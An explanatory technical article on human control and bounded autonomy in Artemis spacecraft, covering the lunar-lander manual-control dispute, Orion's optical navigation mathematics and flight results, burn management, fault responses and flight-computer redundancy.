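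In deep space, this authority continues after docking. The crew keep it until the uncrewed craft is fully part of the combined vehicle, its navigation and control systems are safe, and the combined vehicle has control of its attitude. They need it again during undocking, until the craft has left the safety zone. Otherwise, a thruster that fired at the wrong time could turn both ships. Astronauts on the Moon must similarly be able to follow the descent of an uncrewed lander coming down near them and send any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe.

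### The dispute over lunar landers

NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's proposed way of landing Starship meets the intent of the requirement for manual steering. NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, described the disagreement in a 10 March 2026 report on SpaceX and Blue Origin, the two companies building landers for the Artemis lunar programme. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the auditors' finding that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions about manual control.

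The auditors were especially concerned about timing. If the two sides don't settle the matter before the critical design review, when engineers examine the detailed design, automation might become the only way to land, or major changes could be needed late in development. The auditors thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to keep to its schedule.

NASA's case for manual control begins with the crew's survival. The audit, as quoted by ArcaMax, calls manual control a key element of the lander's human-rating certification and part of an essential survival strategy. The audit also cites Apollo, whose astronauts used manual control in all six lunar landings, as The Space Review reported. Those landings show that people can land on the Moon by hand and that the option was valuable with the computers of the time, but not how often a crew would need to intervene with today's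 software.

SpaceX says its approach meets the intent of the requirement. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026), an Italian press account, describes the company as wanting to rely almost entirely on automatic guidance. One reasonable argument for this is that the automatic system, unlike manual flying, will already have been tested on the Moon, because NASA says both companies must land without a crew before astronauts can use their landers. Starship will also be 171 feet (52 metres) tall and might tip over after touchdown. Spaceflight Now reported that slopes near the landing area reach 20 degrees, while NASA's limit for the lander's tilt is 8. A pilot's mistake could have serious consequences on such ground, but so could a computer's failure to detect a slope that an astronaut can see.

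The text of the requirement is more favourable to NASA. The auditors ignored the exceptions when they described manual control as necessary in all phases of flight, but those exceptions involve the atmosphere or a parachute, and a Moon landing involves neither. The danger of switching to manual control can justify omitting an override, but it is not one of the exceptions for steering. Starship would not meet the requirement if its crew could only choose among landing sites or abort paths calculated by its guidance software. It could meet at least the minimum if the crew could send their own steering commands to the flight control system and the lander handled well enough.

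NASA granted SpaceX an earlier manual control waiver for Crew Dragon, the company's capsule for flights to the International Space Station. Astronauts still had controls, as Lega Nerd reports that the two sides compromised on manual flying through touchscreens. But SpaceX had already flown the cargo version of Dragon for years, and the lunar Starship will have no comparable record before it carries people. The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, and SpacePolicyOnline reports that the agency agreed. In a later article, the NASA Office of Inspector General still described the disagreement as unresolved.

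China seems to be keeping a manual option for its lunar lander, Lanyue. Astronauts have practised landings in a simulator with controls for overriding the automatic touchdown, according to the newsletter Moon Monday, and engineers use their feedback to improve the lander. This training doesn't establish that China has a requirement for crew control as broad as NASA's.

If SpaceX seeks a waiver, the programme managers can't grant it alone. Under the deep-space requirements, which appear to cover the landers, the head of NASA's exploration systems directorate has to endorse it and is accountable for accepting the risk. The agency's chiefs of safety, engineering and health must also agree, along with the director of the Johnson Space Center.

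## Optical navigation on Orion

Beyond the reach of GPS satellites, Orion normally gets its position from Earth. NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large tracking dishes, measures the radio signals that pass between the ground and the capsule, and controllers use the measurements to send Orion an updated position and velocity. A permanent loss of communication would end these updates, and without another way to navigate, the crew could miss the narrow path into the atmosphere that a safe landing requires.

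Orion has a camera that photographs the Moon or the Earth, and software that calculates the ship's position from the pictures. NASA's *Avionics and Software* (2026) describes the camera as part of the emergency return system, which would bring the crew home without help from the ground. The software is a clear case of bounded autonomy because it has a single task and preset checks.

Holt, D'Souza and Saley, in *Orion Optical Navigation Progress Toward Exploration Mission 1*, trace Orion's method to the "method of lunar distances" that sailors used in the 18th century. Apollo's crews had the same kind of backup, but they took the sightings themselves with a sextant built into the ship, so the system was autonomous in NASA's sense but not automated. On Orion, a computer does the observing. Inman, Holt and colleagues, in *Artemis I Optical Navigation System Performance*, believe Orion's system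 is the first of this type to process its pictures entirely on board without human help. A robotic probe near the Moon has also navigated from pictures of the Moon and Earth, according to *autoNGC Flight OpNav Experiment Results on CAPSTONE*.

The camera has a 5.3-megapixel black-and-white sensor, according to Vision Systems Design's *Precision Optics Enabling Lunar Navigation*. Each pixel covers 28.2 arcseconds of sky (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). NASA mounted the camera on the same rigid bench as Orion's two star trackers, cameras that determine which way the ship is pointing by recognising star patterns. The image software runs on a camera-control computer separate from the main flight computers.

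### A navigation pass

To save weight and avoid moving parts, the designers fixed the camera to Orion, so the whole ship has to turn to take a picture. Turning moves the ship out of the tail-to-Sun position that keeps its temperature stable, which limits how long it can spend taking pictures. Engineers chose one two-hour session, or pass, about every 24 hours, and in an emergency they would schedule a pass before each engine burn.

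*Demonstration of the Orion Optical Navigation System on Artemis I*, by Inman, describes the imaging sequence. The camera warms up for an hour, photographs stars for ten minutes to calibrate itself, and waits up to 15 minutes while Orion turns towards the Moon or Earth and stops wobbling. The camera then photographs that target for two hours, taking one picture every 30 seconds on Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of late 2022.

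People made most of the choices in this sequence. Before Artemis I, engineers chose a target for each pass based on its distance and lighting, and prepared tables of exposure times. During the flight, controllers commanded the turns and the pictures. The main thing the software could change on its own was the exposure time, which it lengthened or shortened for the next picture if the bright edge of the Moon or Earth was under- or overexposed. If contact with the ground had failed after NASA certified the system, optical navigation would have started automatically as the primary source of position.

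### From a picture to a position

The calibration before each pass corrects for changes since the ground tests. Software finds stars in the pictures, matches them to a catalogue, and adjusts its model of the camera until the predicted and observed star positions agree as closely as possible. The model includes lens distortion and the angle between the camera and each star tracker. On Artemis I, that angle had shifted by about 100 arcseconds between the ground and space. Uncorrected, a shift of this size would make the Moon appear about 120 kilometres to one side of its true position when Orion was 252,000 kilometres away.

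When the camera photographs the target, the software scans the picture in the direction of the incoming sunlight to find the lit edge, or limb. It locates the limb to the nearest pixel, then uses the brightness of the surrounding pixels to estimate where within a pixel the edge falls. Each limb point has coordinates *u* and *v* in the picture, which the software writes as a column of three numbers, u = [*u*; *v*; 1]. The calibrated camera matrix K converts this into a direction in space:

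x = K⁻¹u

The next steps use the Christian-Robinson algorithm, named after the two engineers who published it in 2016. The Earth and Moon are not perfect spheres, so the algorithm treats each as an ellipsoid with three half-axes of lengths *a*, *b* and *c*. It then stretches space so that the ellipsoid becomes a sphere with a radius of 1:

s = Bx, where B = DT and D = diag(1/*a*, 1/*b*, 1/*c*)

T is the rotation from the camera's axes to those of the Moon or Earth, and D is a matrix with those three values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The software calculates T from the ship's orientation, which the star trackers measure, and the orientation of the Moon or Earth, which the onboard tables give.

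Stretching keeps straight lines straight, and a line that grazes the ellipsoid still grazes the sphere afterwards. All the lines from one viewpoint that graze a sphere form a circular cone, so each makes the same angle with the line to the centre. The software shortens or lengthens each s to a length of 1, which gives s′, and looks for a single vector n that satisfies the same equation for every limb point:

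s′ᵀn = 1

The left side multiplies the matching components of the two vectors and adds the results. Since n has three unknown components, three well-placed limb points would be enough in principle. A real picture supplies many more, each slightly wrong, and the software chooses the n that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. This is an ordinary linear least-squares problem. The position r of the target's centre, relative to the camera, follows directly:

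r = (nᵀn − 1)^(−1/2) TᵀD⁻¹n

The last formula comes from a right-angled triangle. Let p = Br be the centre's position in the stretched space. A grazing line is perpendicular to the sphere's radius at the point of contact, so the distance from the camera to that point is √(pᵀp − 1), which also equals s′ᵀp. Dividing both sides by the square root gives s′ᵀn = 1, with n = p/√(pᵀp − 1). Solving for p and undoing the stretch gives r. For a perfect sphere of radius *R* at distance *ρ*, this reduces to the rule that the sine of half the apparent angular diameter is *R*/*ρ*.

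The software expresses r as a distance and two bearing angles and sends them to the navigation software. Orion can't estimate its velocity from one picture, so it has to combine pictures taken over the whole pass.

### Why a direct solution is easier to check

Unlike many image-processing methods, the Christian-Robinson algorithm doesn't need to start from a guess and refine it in repeated steps. Inman and colleagues list this among its advantages, along with its speed, its exact treatment of an ellipsoid's outline, and its ability to work without a model of how the surface reflects light.

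These properties make the algorithm easier to verify. For a given number of limb points, it performs a fixed sequence of calculations, so engineers can work out how long it will take. They don't have to show that it converges from every starting point, or that it can't settle on a wrong answer that looks better than nearby ones. The result also doesn't depend on Orion's previous position estimate. This matters most in an emergency, because that estimate may have been drifting since the last message from Earth.

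NASA also flew an iterative method, which starts from the direct method's answer and adjusts a model of the bright edge until it fits the picture. It usually converges in five to ten steps, and stops at a fixed maximum if it doesn't. Inman and colleagues compared the two methods on 102 measurements from a single Moon pass. The two methods' average estimates of the Moon's radius differed by 0.036 pixel. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers considered it too small to matter in most cases. At the spacecraft's distance from the Moon, it still corresponds to about 180 kilometres in range, though the expected error from other causes was several times larger. They concluded that NASA could save memory and computing time by dropping the iterative method for pictures of the Moon. They had not yet made the comparison for Earth.

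A simple calculation can still fail if the limb points it receives are wrong. This was difficult to test before Artemis I because few pictures from space came with a precise record of the camera's position, so the engineers relied mainly on computer-generated pictures, for which they knew the correct answer. They included several hundred abnormal cases, with stray light, reflections and heavy radiation damage to the sensor, and tried pictures in which only a thin crescent was lit. They also took two cameras and a star tracker outside in Denver to photograph the real Moon and stars. For tests with the actual electronics, they put a camera in front of a high-resolution display. According to NASA's *Orion Op Nav Testing* (2018), the finished software was under strict configuration control by June 2018, so nobody could change it without a formal review.

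### How distance changes the error

The camera measures direction much more accurately than distance. It judges distance from the target's apparent size, and a distant Moon covers few pixels. When Orion is far from the target, the relative error in distance is about the same as the relative error in apparent radius:

Δ*ρ*/*ρ* ≈ Δ*m*/*m*

Here *m* is the apparent radius in pixels. At 136,300 nautical miles, or about 252,000 kilometres, the Moon has an apparent radius of about 50 pixels. An error of 0.265 pixel is about half a percent of that radius, which shifts the calculated distance by about 1,300 kilometres. At 19,000 nautical miles, the Moon's radius is about 360 pixels, and the same error shifts the distance by 26 kilometres. The error grows with the square of the distance because, at seven times the distance, the Moon appears one-seventh as wide, so the same pixel error is a percentage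 seven times as large, applied to a distance seven times as long.

The table applies an error of 0.265 pixel at four distances from Artemis I. The last column shows the effect of the same error in the position of the target's centre instead of its size.

| Target | Distance | Apparent radius | Error in distance | Error sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 252,000 km | 50 pixels | 1,300 km | 9 km |
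| Moon | 35,000 km | 360 pixels | 26 km | 1.3 km |
| Earth | 155,000 km | 300 pixels | 140 km | 6 km |
| Earth | 96,000 km | 480 pixels | 53 km | 3.5 km |

Orion has to hit a narrow entry corridor, but it can tolerate an error of 1,300 kilometres in one distance measurement because it doesn't rely on that measurement alone. It can combine accurate directions from several passes, much as a surveyor locates a point by sighting it from different places, and its measurements of distance from Earth improve as it approaches. Before the flight, Holt and colleagues calculated how the errors would develop over a representative mission and found that Orion would arrive within the permitted corridor.

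Being close to the Moon brings a problem of its own. The algorithm assumes a smooth ellipsoid, while the real limb has mountains and craters, and these look larger from nearby. Holt and colleagues modelled the uncertainty in the Moon's apparent radius as

σ = √(0.12² + *t*²) pixels

where *t* is the apparent height, in pixels, of 2 kilometres of terrain. At 252,000 kilometres *t* is only about 0.06, so the total is about 0.13 pixel. At 35,000 kilometres *t* is about 0.41 and the total about 0.43. In terms of distance, the expected error falls from about 670 kilometres to about 42. Coming closer still helps, but by a factor of 16, where the geometry alone would give more than 50. The planners avoided passes very close to the Moon, both because of the terrain and because the Moon might not fit in the picture.

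### How Orion checks a measurement

Orion's main computers combine the optical measurements with other information in a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the ship's position and velocity from the laws of motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Orion runs three such filters in parallel, in separate channels with different sensors. On Artemis I, only the third filter used optical measurements, so a problem with the new system would not have spread to the other two.

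The filter can also reject a measurement. Sullivan and D'Souza (2023), in *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission*, explain that it does so when

|measurement − prediction| > *k*√(HPHᵀ + R)

HPHᵀ is the uncertainty of the prediction and R that of the measurement, both expressed as variances, while *k* is a number that engineers set. When the filter's estimate of Orion's position has little uncertainty, it will reject even a measurement that differs moderately from the prediction. After days without good information, it will accept a much larger correction. Repeated rejections could mean that the sensor has failed or that the filter's estimate is wrong.

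The filter is also designed to increase R, the measurement noise covariance, when its prediction is very uncertain. This limits the weight given to each measurement, so that a few precise ones do not make the filter's estimated uncertainty too small.

This check works well for a sudden error, such as a picture in which the software has found the wrong edge. It is much less useful when every picture is wrong by a similar amount, because the filter may treat the error as a real change in position. Orion's filter therefore also estimates slowly changing biases in the optical measurements, but it can distinguish a bias from a real displacement only with other evidence, such as the spacecraft's predicted motion.

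Holt, D'Souza and Wasinger report in *An Overview of the Artemis I Navigation Performance* that software limitations also forced engineers to use the same fixed filter settings for the Moon and the Earth at every distance. The engineers knew that the errors varied with distance and differed between the two bodies. They chose cautious values, which reduced performance somewhat.

### Certification on Artemis I

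Orion made 26 optical navigation passes during Artemis I, 20 of the Moon and six of Earth, and the system processed over 1,000 pictures of the Moon, Earth and stars. NASA used two-hour passes on the way to the Moon to certify the system. Engineers could not see the pictures as the camera took them, but they received detailed diagnostic data. After each pass, they compared the onboard estimate of Orion's position and velocity with ground tracking. The estimate fell within the accuracy limit they had set before launch, and NASA declared the system ready for use before Orion made its first lunar flyby. Later passes lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and collected pictures for study.

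During the flight, an acceptance check rejected one of 30 calibrations because the star positions did not fit the camera model closely enough. Engineers examined the pictures and found a cluster of bright pixels near a star in a single frame, but not in the frames before or after it. It was probably a radiation hit on the sensor, which the software had mistaken for a star. The check kept a bad calibration out of use, but it discarded a whole set of pictures because of one false star. Engineers have changed the software for later missions so that it removes the false star and keeps the rest.

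The camera also needed calibration less often than planned. Its settings shifted between the ground and space but then remained fairly stable, and direct sunlight on the mounting bench changed the alignment by less than 20 arcseconds. Inman and colleagues concluded that the camera must be calibrated once in orbit but does not need recalibration before every pass.

The Moon measurements agreed well with the predictions. During the main certification pass, at 252,000 kilometres, the direct method underestimated the Moon's radius by an average of 0.265 pixel, well within three times the predicted uncertainty. Individual results varied by only about 0.03 pixel around that average, so taking more pictures would have done little to reduce the error, which came mainly from the shape of the terrain along the limb. Orion carries no map of this terrain, so the designers had assumed an average bias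 of zero and enlarged the expected uncertainty to account for the mountains. The flight supported that choice, because each pass had a different bias.

The evidence for the bearings is weaker. To measure an error, the engineers needed to know where the camera was pointing, and their best estimate was uncertain by about 36 arcseconds, or 1.3 pixels. The average errors they found were smaller than that, so the flight could not confirm the bearings to a fraction of a pixel. In the backup Moon pass, some errors in the direction of the Sun exceeded the predicted limits. Inman and colleagues attribute this to the uncertain pointing, which is plausible.

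### The error in the Earth measurements

Earth was harder to measure because its atmosphere blurs the edge. The software detects an edge somewhere in the atmosphere, so engineers have to add its height above the surface to Earth's radius. They had few suitable pictures of Earth and chose 35 kilometres as a reasonable guess. In the pictures from the certification passes, the detected edge was about 25 kilometres up.

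The excess made Earth's assumed radius too large, so the software overestimated the distance to Earth. At 155,000 kilometres, an extra 10 kilometres in the radius adds about 240 kilometres to the calculated distance. The errors in Earth's apparent radius were outside the predicted limits in both certification passes.

Exposure control added to the problem. Clouds and the Antarctic ice sheet made the first pictures much too bright, so the software shortened the exposure from 200 microseconds until it reached the camera's minimum, then switched back and forth between 1 and 50 microseconds. Each switch changed the measured radius by almost half a pixel, equivalent to about 250 kilometres in distance, even though the feedback loop stayed within its limits.

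The filter nevertheless accepted every optical measurement on the mission, more than 700. Sullivan and D'Souza found that the measurements in the first Earth pass initially differed from the predictions by about a million feet, or 300 kilometres. After about half an hour, the distance measurements were scattered around the filter's predictions. By the end of the pass, the filter had estimated that the measurements of Earth's radius were about 12 kilometres too small. A radius error of that size corresponds to a distance error of about 300 kilometres, so the filter seems to have correctly attributed most of the disagreement to a bias in the measurements.

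The system could pass certification even though its Earth measurements did not match their predicted errors, because the certification limit applied to the estimate of Orion's position and velocity after filtering. The filter started from a good estimate based on ground tracking, which helped it identify the constant error in the distance. After a long loss of contact, the starting estimate would be less certain, and that error might be harder to identify. Artemis I never lost contact permanently and did not have to fly home on optical measurements alone.

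When the engineers reprocessed the Earth pictures on the ground with a value of 25 kilometres, the errors fell considerably. But they had derived that value from the certification pictures, so the improvement does not show how well it will work on another flight with different lighting and clouds. The exercise does show that they could trace the fault to one number with a physical meaning and correct it without changing the algorithm.

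### Artemis II

Artemis II took a crew around the Moon in April 2026. NASA had planned daily passes to collect pictures, with optical navigation ready to become the primary source of position if communications failed. Melendrez, who leads the integration of Orion's imaging equipment, lists only one optical navigation camera for the mission, although Orion has two star trackers. The lack of a spare camera is easier to justify because the crew would need the system only after losing communications.

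As of early October 2026, NASA does not appear to have published an accuracy assessment of optical navigation on Artemis II. Schneider Optics, the camera's lens supplier, states in a press release, *Schneider-Kreuznach Lens Supports Optical Navigation For NASA's Artemis Missions* (2026), that the lenses performed successfully on both flights and will fly again on Artemis III. This is evidence that the optics worked, but the release gives no measurements to show whether the position fixes were accurate or whether the corrected atmosphere value solved the problem with Earth.

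NASA reports that Orion splashed down 2.9 miles (4.7 kilometres) from its target and reached the atmosphere within one mile per hour of its predicted speed. However, Orion normally navigated by ground tracking, so these figures do not measure the camera's accuracy.

Much of the material for such a test is becoming public. NAIF (2026), the NASA group that archives spacecraft trajectories, has released a reconstruction of Orion's path, which the agency cleared for publication on 1 July. The *Artemis II Lunar Science Data User Guide* (Baker, Banks and colleagues, 2026) covers Orion's optical navigation camera along with other cameras on the spacecraft. If the archived pictures have accurate times and enough data on where the camera was pointing, outside researchers could run the Christian-Robinson algorithm on them and compare the results with the reconstructed path.

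## Burn execution and backup control on Orion

A good position estimate helps Orion only if the spacecraft can also fire its engines at the right time, in the right direction and for the right duration. Artemis II's most important engine firing, or burn, was the translunar injection on 2 April 2026, which sent the crew out of Earth orbit towards the Moon. The main engine fired for five minutes and 50 seconds, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026). The plan was five minutes and 49 seconds, for a change in velocity of 1,274 feet (388 metres) per second, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026).

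Software ran the burn, but NASA assigned the astronaut Christina Koch to spend the morning setting up Orion's systems, and mission managers had to vote "Go" before the engine could fire.

*Orion Burn Management, Nominal and Response to Failures* (Odegard, Goodman and colleagues, 2016) describes one procedure for almost every burn that Orion makes in orbit. Some details may have changed since then and before Artemis II, but *Historical Retrospective on Orion GNC Design* (Gay, Dannemiller and colleagues) describes the same main programs flying on Artemis I.

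### From burn plan to ignition

While Orion is in contact with Earth, Mission Control sends it a path to follow and a burn plan, which lists the settings for each remaining burn. These include the ignition time, the engine, the target, the position of the solar arrays and the acceptable error at the end. The steps are much the same for every burn, so engineers can write and verify one sequence before launch and change only the settings in flight.

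Before each burn, an onboard program called the Two-Level Targeter calculates targets for all the remaining burns. Mission Control calculates its own targets, compares the two sets and can tell Orion to use either. Apollo relied more on the ground. *Advances in Orion's On-Orbit Guidance and Targeting System Architecture*, by Scarritt, Fill and Robinson, explains that Mission Control normally computed each Apollo burn and sent the velocity change for the ship to carry out. Orion can still work this way. NASA's flight updates do not specify which set of targets Orion used for the translunar injection.

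Orion then aligns its inertial measurement units, the gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure its rotation and acceleration. It turns to the right attitude, positions its solar arrays to limit the strain on them, and prepares the engine. The crew or Mission Control can skip some steps, such as the alignment or a test of the engine's steering. The burn plan has separate settings to authorise the turn and the burn. Before ignition, the software must also receive a final "Authority to Proceed" command from the crew or Mission Control, and it treats a missing command as a failure.

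### Steering and cutoff

Orion's guidance program works with a quantity called velocity-to-be-gained, written **v**_go. This is the change in velocity that the engine still has to produce, including its direction. Before ignition, the program starts with an estimate of **v**_go, predicts the velocity **v**_p that the ship would have at cutoff, and compares it with the velocity **v**_d that it needs. In simplified form, it then corrects the estimate:

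**v**_go (new) = **v**_go (old) + (**v**_d − **v**_p)

The program repeats this until the difference is small enough. It can't calculate the answer in one step because gravity changes the ship's velocity during the burn by an amount that depends on the path the burn produces.

After ignition, the program updates the steering and the cutoff time once a second, with at most two rounds of correction each time. If the engine is slightly weak, **v**_go shrinks more slowly and the program moves the cutoff later. For an engine with constant thrust, the time remaining is

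*t* = (*m*/*ṁ*)(1 − e^(−*v*_go/*v*_e))

where *m* is the ship's mass, *ṁ* is the rate at which it burns propellant and *v*_e is the speed of the exhaust. NASA gives Orion's mass at the time of the burn as 58,000 pounds (26,300 kilograms). Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission just committed to leaving Earth orbit* reports 6,000 pounds of thrust and 6,700 pounds of propellant. With these figures, the formula gives about 360 seconds, close to the actual 350.

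NASA's report of the burn gives 6,700 pounds of thrust and only 1,000 pounds of fuel, which seems to be a mistake. Producing this burn from 1,000 pounds of propellant would require an exhaust speed of about 20 kilometres a second, far faster than any chemical engine can reach. NASA's mission plan also gives a different thrust, 6,000 pounds.

Shortly before cutoff, guidance stops changing the steering direction. By then **v**_go is close to zero, so a tiny error could swing its direction sharply and make the ship turn needlessly. After the engine stops, the program keeps calculating how much velocity is still missing. If the amount exceeds the limit for that burn, Orion can correct it automatically with small thrusters, provided the crew authorise this, or the crew can correct it by hand.

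### What stops a burn early

The crew and Mission Control can cancel a burn before ignition or stop it afterwards. Odegard and colleagues also list 15 failures that trigger an automatic response. They include an engine failure, excessive pressure in a propellant tank and too large an error in the ship's attitude. To keep the software simple, the engineers used only six responses:

| Response | What Orion does |
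|---|---|
| Cancel | Does not start the burn |
| Stop | Shuts down the engine and leaves the remaining velocity error uncorrected |
| Change engines | Continues with a less powerful engine, if the burn plan allows it |
| Delay | Waits up to a set time for the problem to clear |
| Use earlier steering | Follows the last good steering solution and stops on a timer |
| Use ground targets | Replaces the onboard targets with ones that Mission Control sent earlier |

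The software's response to a fault depends partly on how important the burn is. A critical burn has to succeed to keep the crew safe, a mandatory burn has to succeed for the mission to meet its goals, and a non-critical burn can wait. If the main engine's steering mechanism fails its check before a non-critical burn, the software cancels the burn so people can investigate. Before a critical or mandatory burn, it switches to the auxiliary engines, which don't need the mechanism. After ignition, it ignores that warning and reacts only if the ship points or turns incorrectly, because a faulty sensor might otherwise stop a good burn.

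By these definitions, the translunar injection was probably mandatory at the moment of ignition. Without it, the crew could not have gone to the Moon, but they would still have been in Earth orbit.

Orion has three inertial measurement units, so two can outvote a faulty one. If one has already failed and the remaining two disagree, the software can't determine which is right. It can still finish the burn by following an earlier guidance solution, because each solution covers the whole remaining burn. A timer then replaces the unreliable velocity measurement.

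Six responses are easier to verify than a separate one for every failure, but Odegard and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen response may not always be the best. They also assumed that two triggers would not occur together. They left some choices to people. For example, a nitrogen leak could leave the main engine with only one more start. The software could perform the next burn normally, but a person might prefer to save that start for a more important burn. The crew and Mission Control can also disable a trigger if they believe it is a false alarm.

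### How a free return reduces the risk

The translunar injection put Artemis II on a free-return path, on which the Moon's gravity bends the ship's course back towards Earth. The same burn therefore set up most of the journey home. In 2016, NASA was planning to send the first crewed Orion into a high orbit around the Moon. Unlike Artemis II, that mission would have needed one large burn to enter lunar orbit and another, the trans-Earth injection, to leave it. *Implementation of an Autonomous Multi-Maneuver Targeting Sequence for Lunar Trans-Earth Injection* describes this second burn as the only way for a crew to get home from the Moon.

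Orion still needs some later burns on a free return, because it must enter the atmosphere within a narrow corridor and small errors grow over several days. Gay and colleagues expected that gas vented by the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the cabin would also disturb a crewed Orion's path. NASA planned three small corrections on the way out and three on the way back. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 9* (2026) reports that the second return correction lasted nine seconds and changed the velocity by 5.3 feet (1.6 metres) per second, about 1/240 of the change planned for the translunar injection. Orion can make corrections this small without its main engine. If it misses an early one, it may be able to make up for it later, though often with more propellant.

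If the engine stopped partway through the translunar injection, Orion would be on neither its original orbit nor the free-return path. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight, Harpold, Brown and colleagues prepared for such cases in *Artemis I Off-Nominal-Trajectory Design and Optimization*, designing alternative missions, recoveries from a late or partial burn, and early returns to Earth. For cases in which recovery was impossible, they also designed paths to dispose of the spacecraft, which would not be an option with a crew aboard.

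### Returning without contact

NASA requires Orion to be able to bring its crew home after a permanent loss of communication, with no voice link, commands or tracking from the ground. Such a loss would take several failures. Optical navigation would then supply the ship's position, and the targeting and guidance programs would calculate and fly the remaining burns.

The slides accompanying *Historical Retrospective on Orion GNC Design* (Gay, 2024) state that Orion must then "plan, target, and execute" every burn it needs to get home. "Plan" slightly overstates the software's role, because the slides also note that the Two-Level Targeter does not create burn plans. Artemis I carried one plan for the normal mission and another for a loss of communication. Mission Control could determine which plan Orion would use if contact ended by setting up commands in advance that flight events would trigger.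 People therefore chose the general route home beforehand, and the software worked out the details from the ship's actual position.

The Two-Level Targeter starts with a series of points along the planned path, each with a position, velocity and time. Mission Control generates them with Copernicus, a trajectory program that needs too much computing power to run on the ship. The targeter then alternates between two calculations:

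1. It adjusts the velocity at each point until every section of the path ends where the next one begins. Where the velocity has to change abruptly, Orion needs a burn.
2. It moves the points in space and time to reduce the size of the burns and meet other constraints, such as the angle at which Orion enters the atmosphere. This breaks the path apart slightly, so it goes back to the first calculation.

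Because there are usually more positions and times to adjust than constraints to meet, many different corrections could work. The targeter chooses the smallest. In its general form, this correction is

δ**x** = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹**e**

Here δ**x** contains the changes to the positions and times, **e** is how far the path misses its constraints, and J describes how much each constraint responds to a small change in each position or time. These responses are only approximately linear, as the formula assumes, so the targeter has to repeat the calculation.

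This makes the targeter harder to verify than the direct method Orion uses to find its position from a picture, because the targeter might reach its iteration limit before finding an acceptable path. If that happens, Orion can use targets already stored in the burn plan. If guidance then fails during the burn, Orion can continue with the last valid steering solution. A critical burn can therefore go ahead even if one of these programs fails, although the stored targets become less accurate as Orion drifts from its expected path.

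A calculation that finishes normally but gives a bad target is more difficult to handle. Odegard and colleagues did not give the primary software an automatic response to this failure. While Orion is in contact with Earth, Mission Control can catch the error by comparing the targets with its own. After a permanent loss of communication, the crew would have to rely on onboard displays and backup systems instead.

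Orion's eight auxiliary engines together produce 880 pounds of thrust, about a seventh as much as the main engine, and would need roughly 40 minutes to provide the same total push as the translunar injection. The original targeter treated each burn as an instantaneous change in velocity, which is a poor approximation for such a long burn. Scarritt, Marchand and colleagues adapted the method to account for the length of the burn in *An Autonomous Onboard Targeting Algorithm Using Finite Thrust Maneuvers*.

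Astronauts returning without contact would still have to make some decisions, such as which remaining sensors to use if a navigation sensor failed, because Gay and colleagues left most sensor choices to manual commands from the ground or crew. NASA engineers have also studied simpler ways to fly through the atmosphere if guidance is degraded. *Lunar Entry Downmode Options for Orion* examines four approaches intended to keep the capsule from skipping back into space and bring it down in water, even if its estimated position is inaccurate.

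### Four flight computers and a different backup

Orion's main software runs on four flight computer modules. Each module has a pair of processors that run the same program and compare results. If the results differ, perhaps because radiation has flipped a bit in memory, the module stops sending commands, which engineers call "failing silent". The module then resets, gets the ship's current state from the other modules and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds, according to NASA.

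Other spacecraft computers vote by comparing three or more answers and taking the majority. Hodson notes in *There's A Traitor Among Us* that the rocket that launches Orion uses voting, while Orion uses self-checking pairs. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026) quotes a magazine article by Logan Kugler, which explains that a faulty module on Orion should send nothing rather than a wrong answer. Orion can then take commands from the first healthy module in a fixed order of priority, without a vote.

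The processors in a pair must do the same work at the same time, or their results could differ even when both are healthy. HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail* describes how Orion keeps them synchronized by precisely scheduling each calculation and network message. The network uses Time-Triggered Gigabit Ethernet, which reserves fixed times for urgent data, such as navigation measurements, so that other traffic can't delay it. File transfers use the gaps, and less important traffic uses whatever capacity remains, so the crew's video calls can share a network with the engine controls without delaying commands.

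Self-checking works well against radiation because a stray particle is unlikely to cause the same error in both processors. It does not protect against a common-mode failure, such as a mistake in the program that all four modules share.

For this reason, Orion also has a backup computer with a different type of processor and independently written software. It covers flight in orbit and the descent to Earth. HotHardware reports that if all four main modules fail, the backup can steady the ship, point the solar arrays at the Sun and restore contact with Earth. This resembles a robotic probe's safe mode, but NASA states that the backup can also complete a critical event, such as an orbit-changing burn or reentry, without the primary system.

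### An engine out of control for 22 seconds

The 22-second reset could be alarming if it meant that nobody was controlling the engine during that time. With 6,000 pounds of thrust, or about 26,700 newtons, and a mass of 26,300 kilograms, Orion's acceleration at the start of the translunar injection was

*a* = *F*/*m* = 26,700/26,300 ≈ 1.01 metres per second squared

Over 22 seconds, the engine would change the ship's velocity by

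Δ*v* = *at* = 1.01 × 22 ≈ 22 metres per second

That is about 73 feet per second, or 14 times the size of the correction Orion made on flight day 9. Ignoring gravity, an error of 22 metres per second would put the ship about 1,900 kilometres from its intended position after one day. If the engine ran for 22 seconds too long at the end of the burn, the error would be about 25 metres per second because the ship would be lighter by then. If the engine pushed at right angles to the intended direction for 22 seconds, the error would be about 31 metres per second because Orion would gain unwanted velocity and miss the velocity it needed.

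One module's reset does not cause any of these errors, because the other three are already running the same guidance software. They continue to steer the spacecraft and can shut down the engine on time. Restoring the fourth module takes 22 seconds, during which Orion has less protection against another failure. A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026) quotes the magazine article's claim that Orion could lose three modules within 22 seconds and continue safely on the last.

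The calculation matters more if all four modules fail during a burn and the backup has to take over. NASA's description of the system does not specify how long the takeover would take. At the start of the translunar injection, each second of uncontrolled thrust would add about one metre per second to the velocity error.

### Flying Orion by hand

Artemis II's crew tested manual control at two points in the mission. About three hours after launch, Reid Wiseman and Victor Glover flew Orion around the rocket's detached upper stage to practise for future dockings. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* reports that the test lasted about 70 minutes. Orion turned automatically to face the stage and stopped about 300 feet (90 metres) away. The crew used Orion's sensors and small thrusters.

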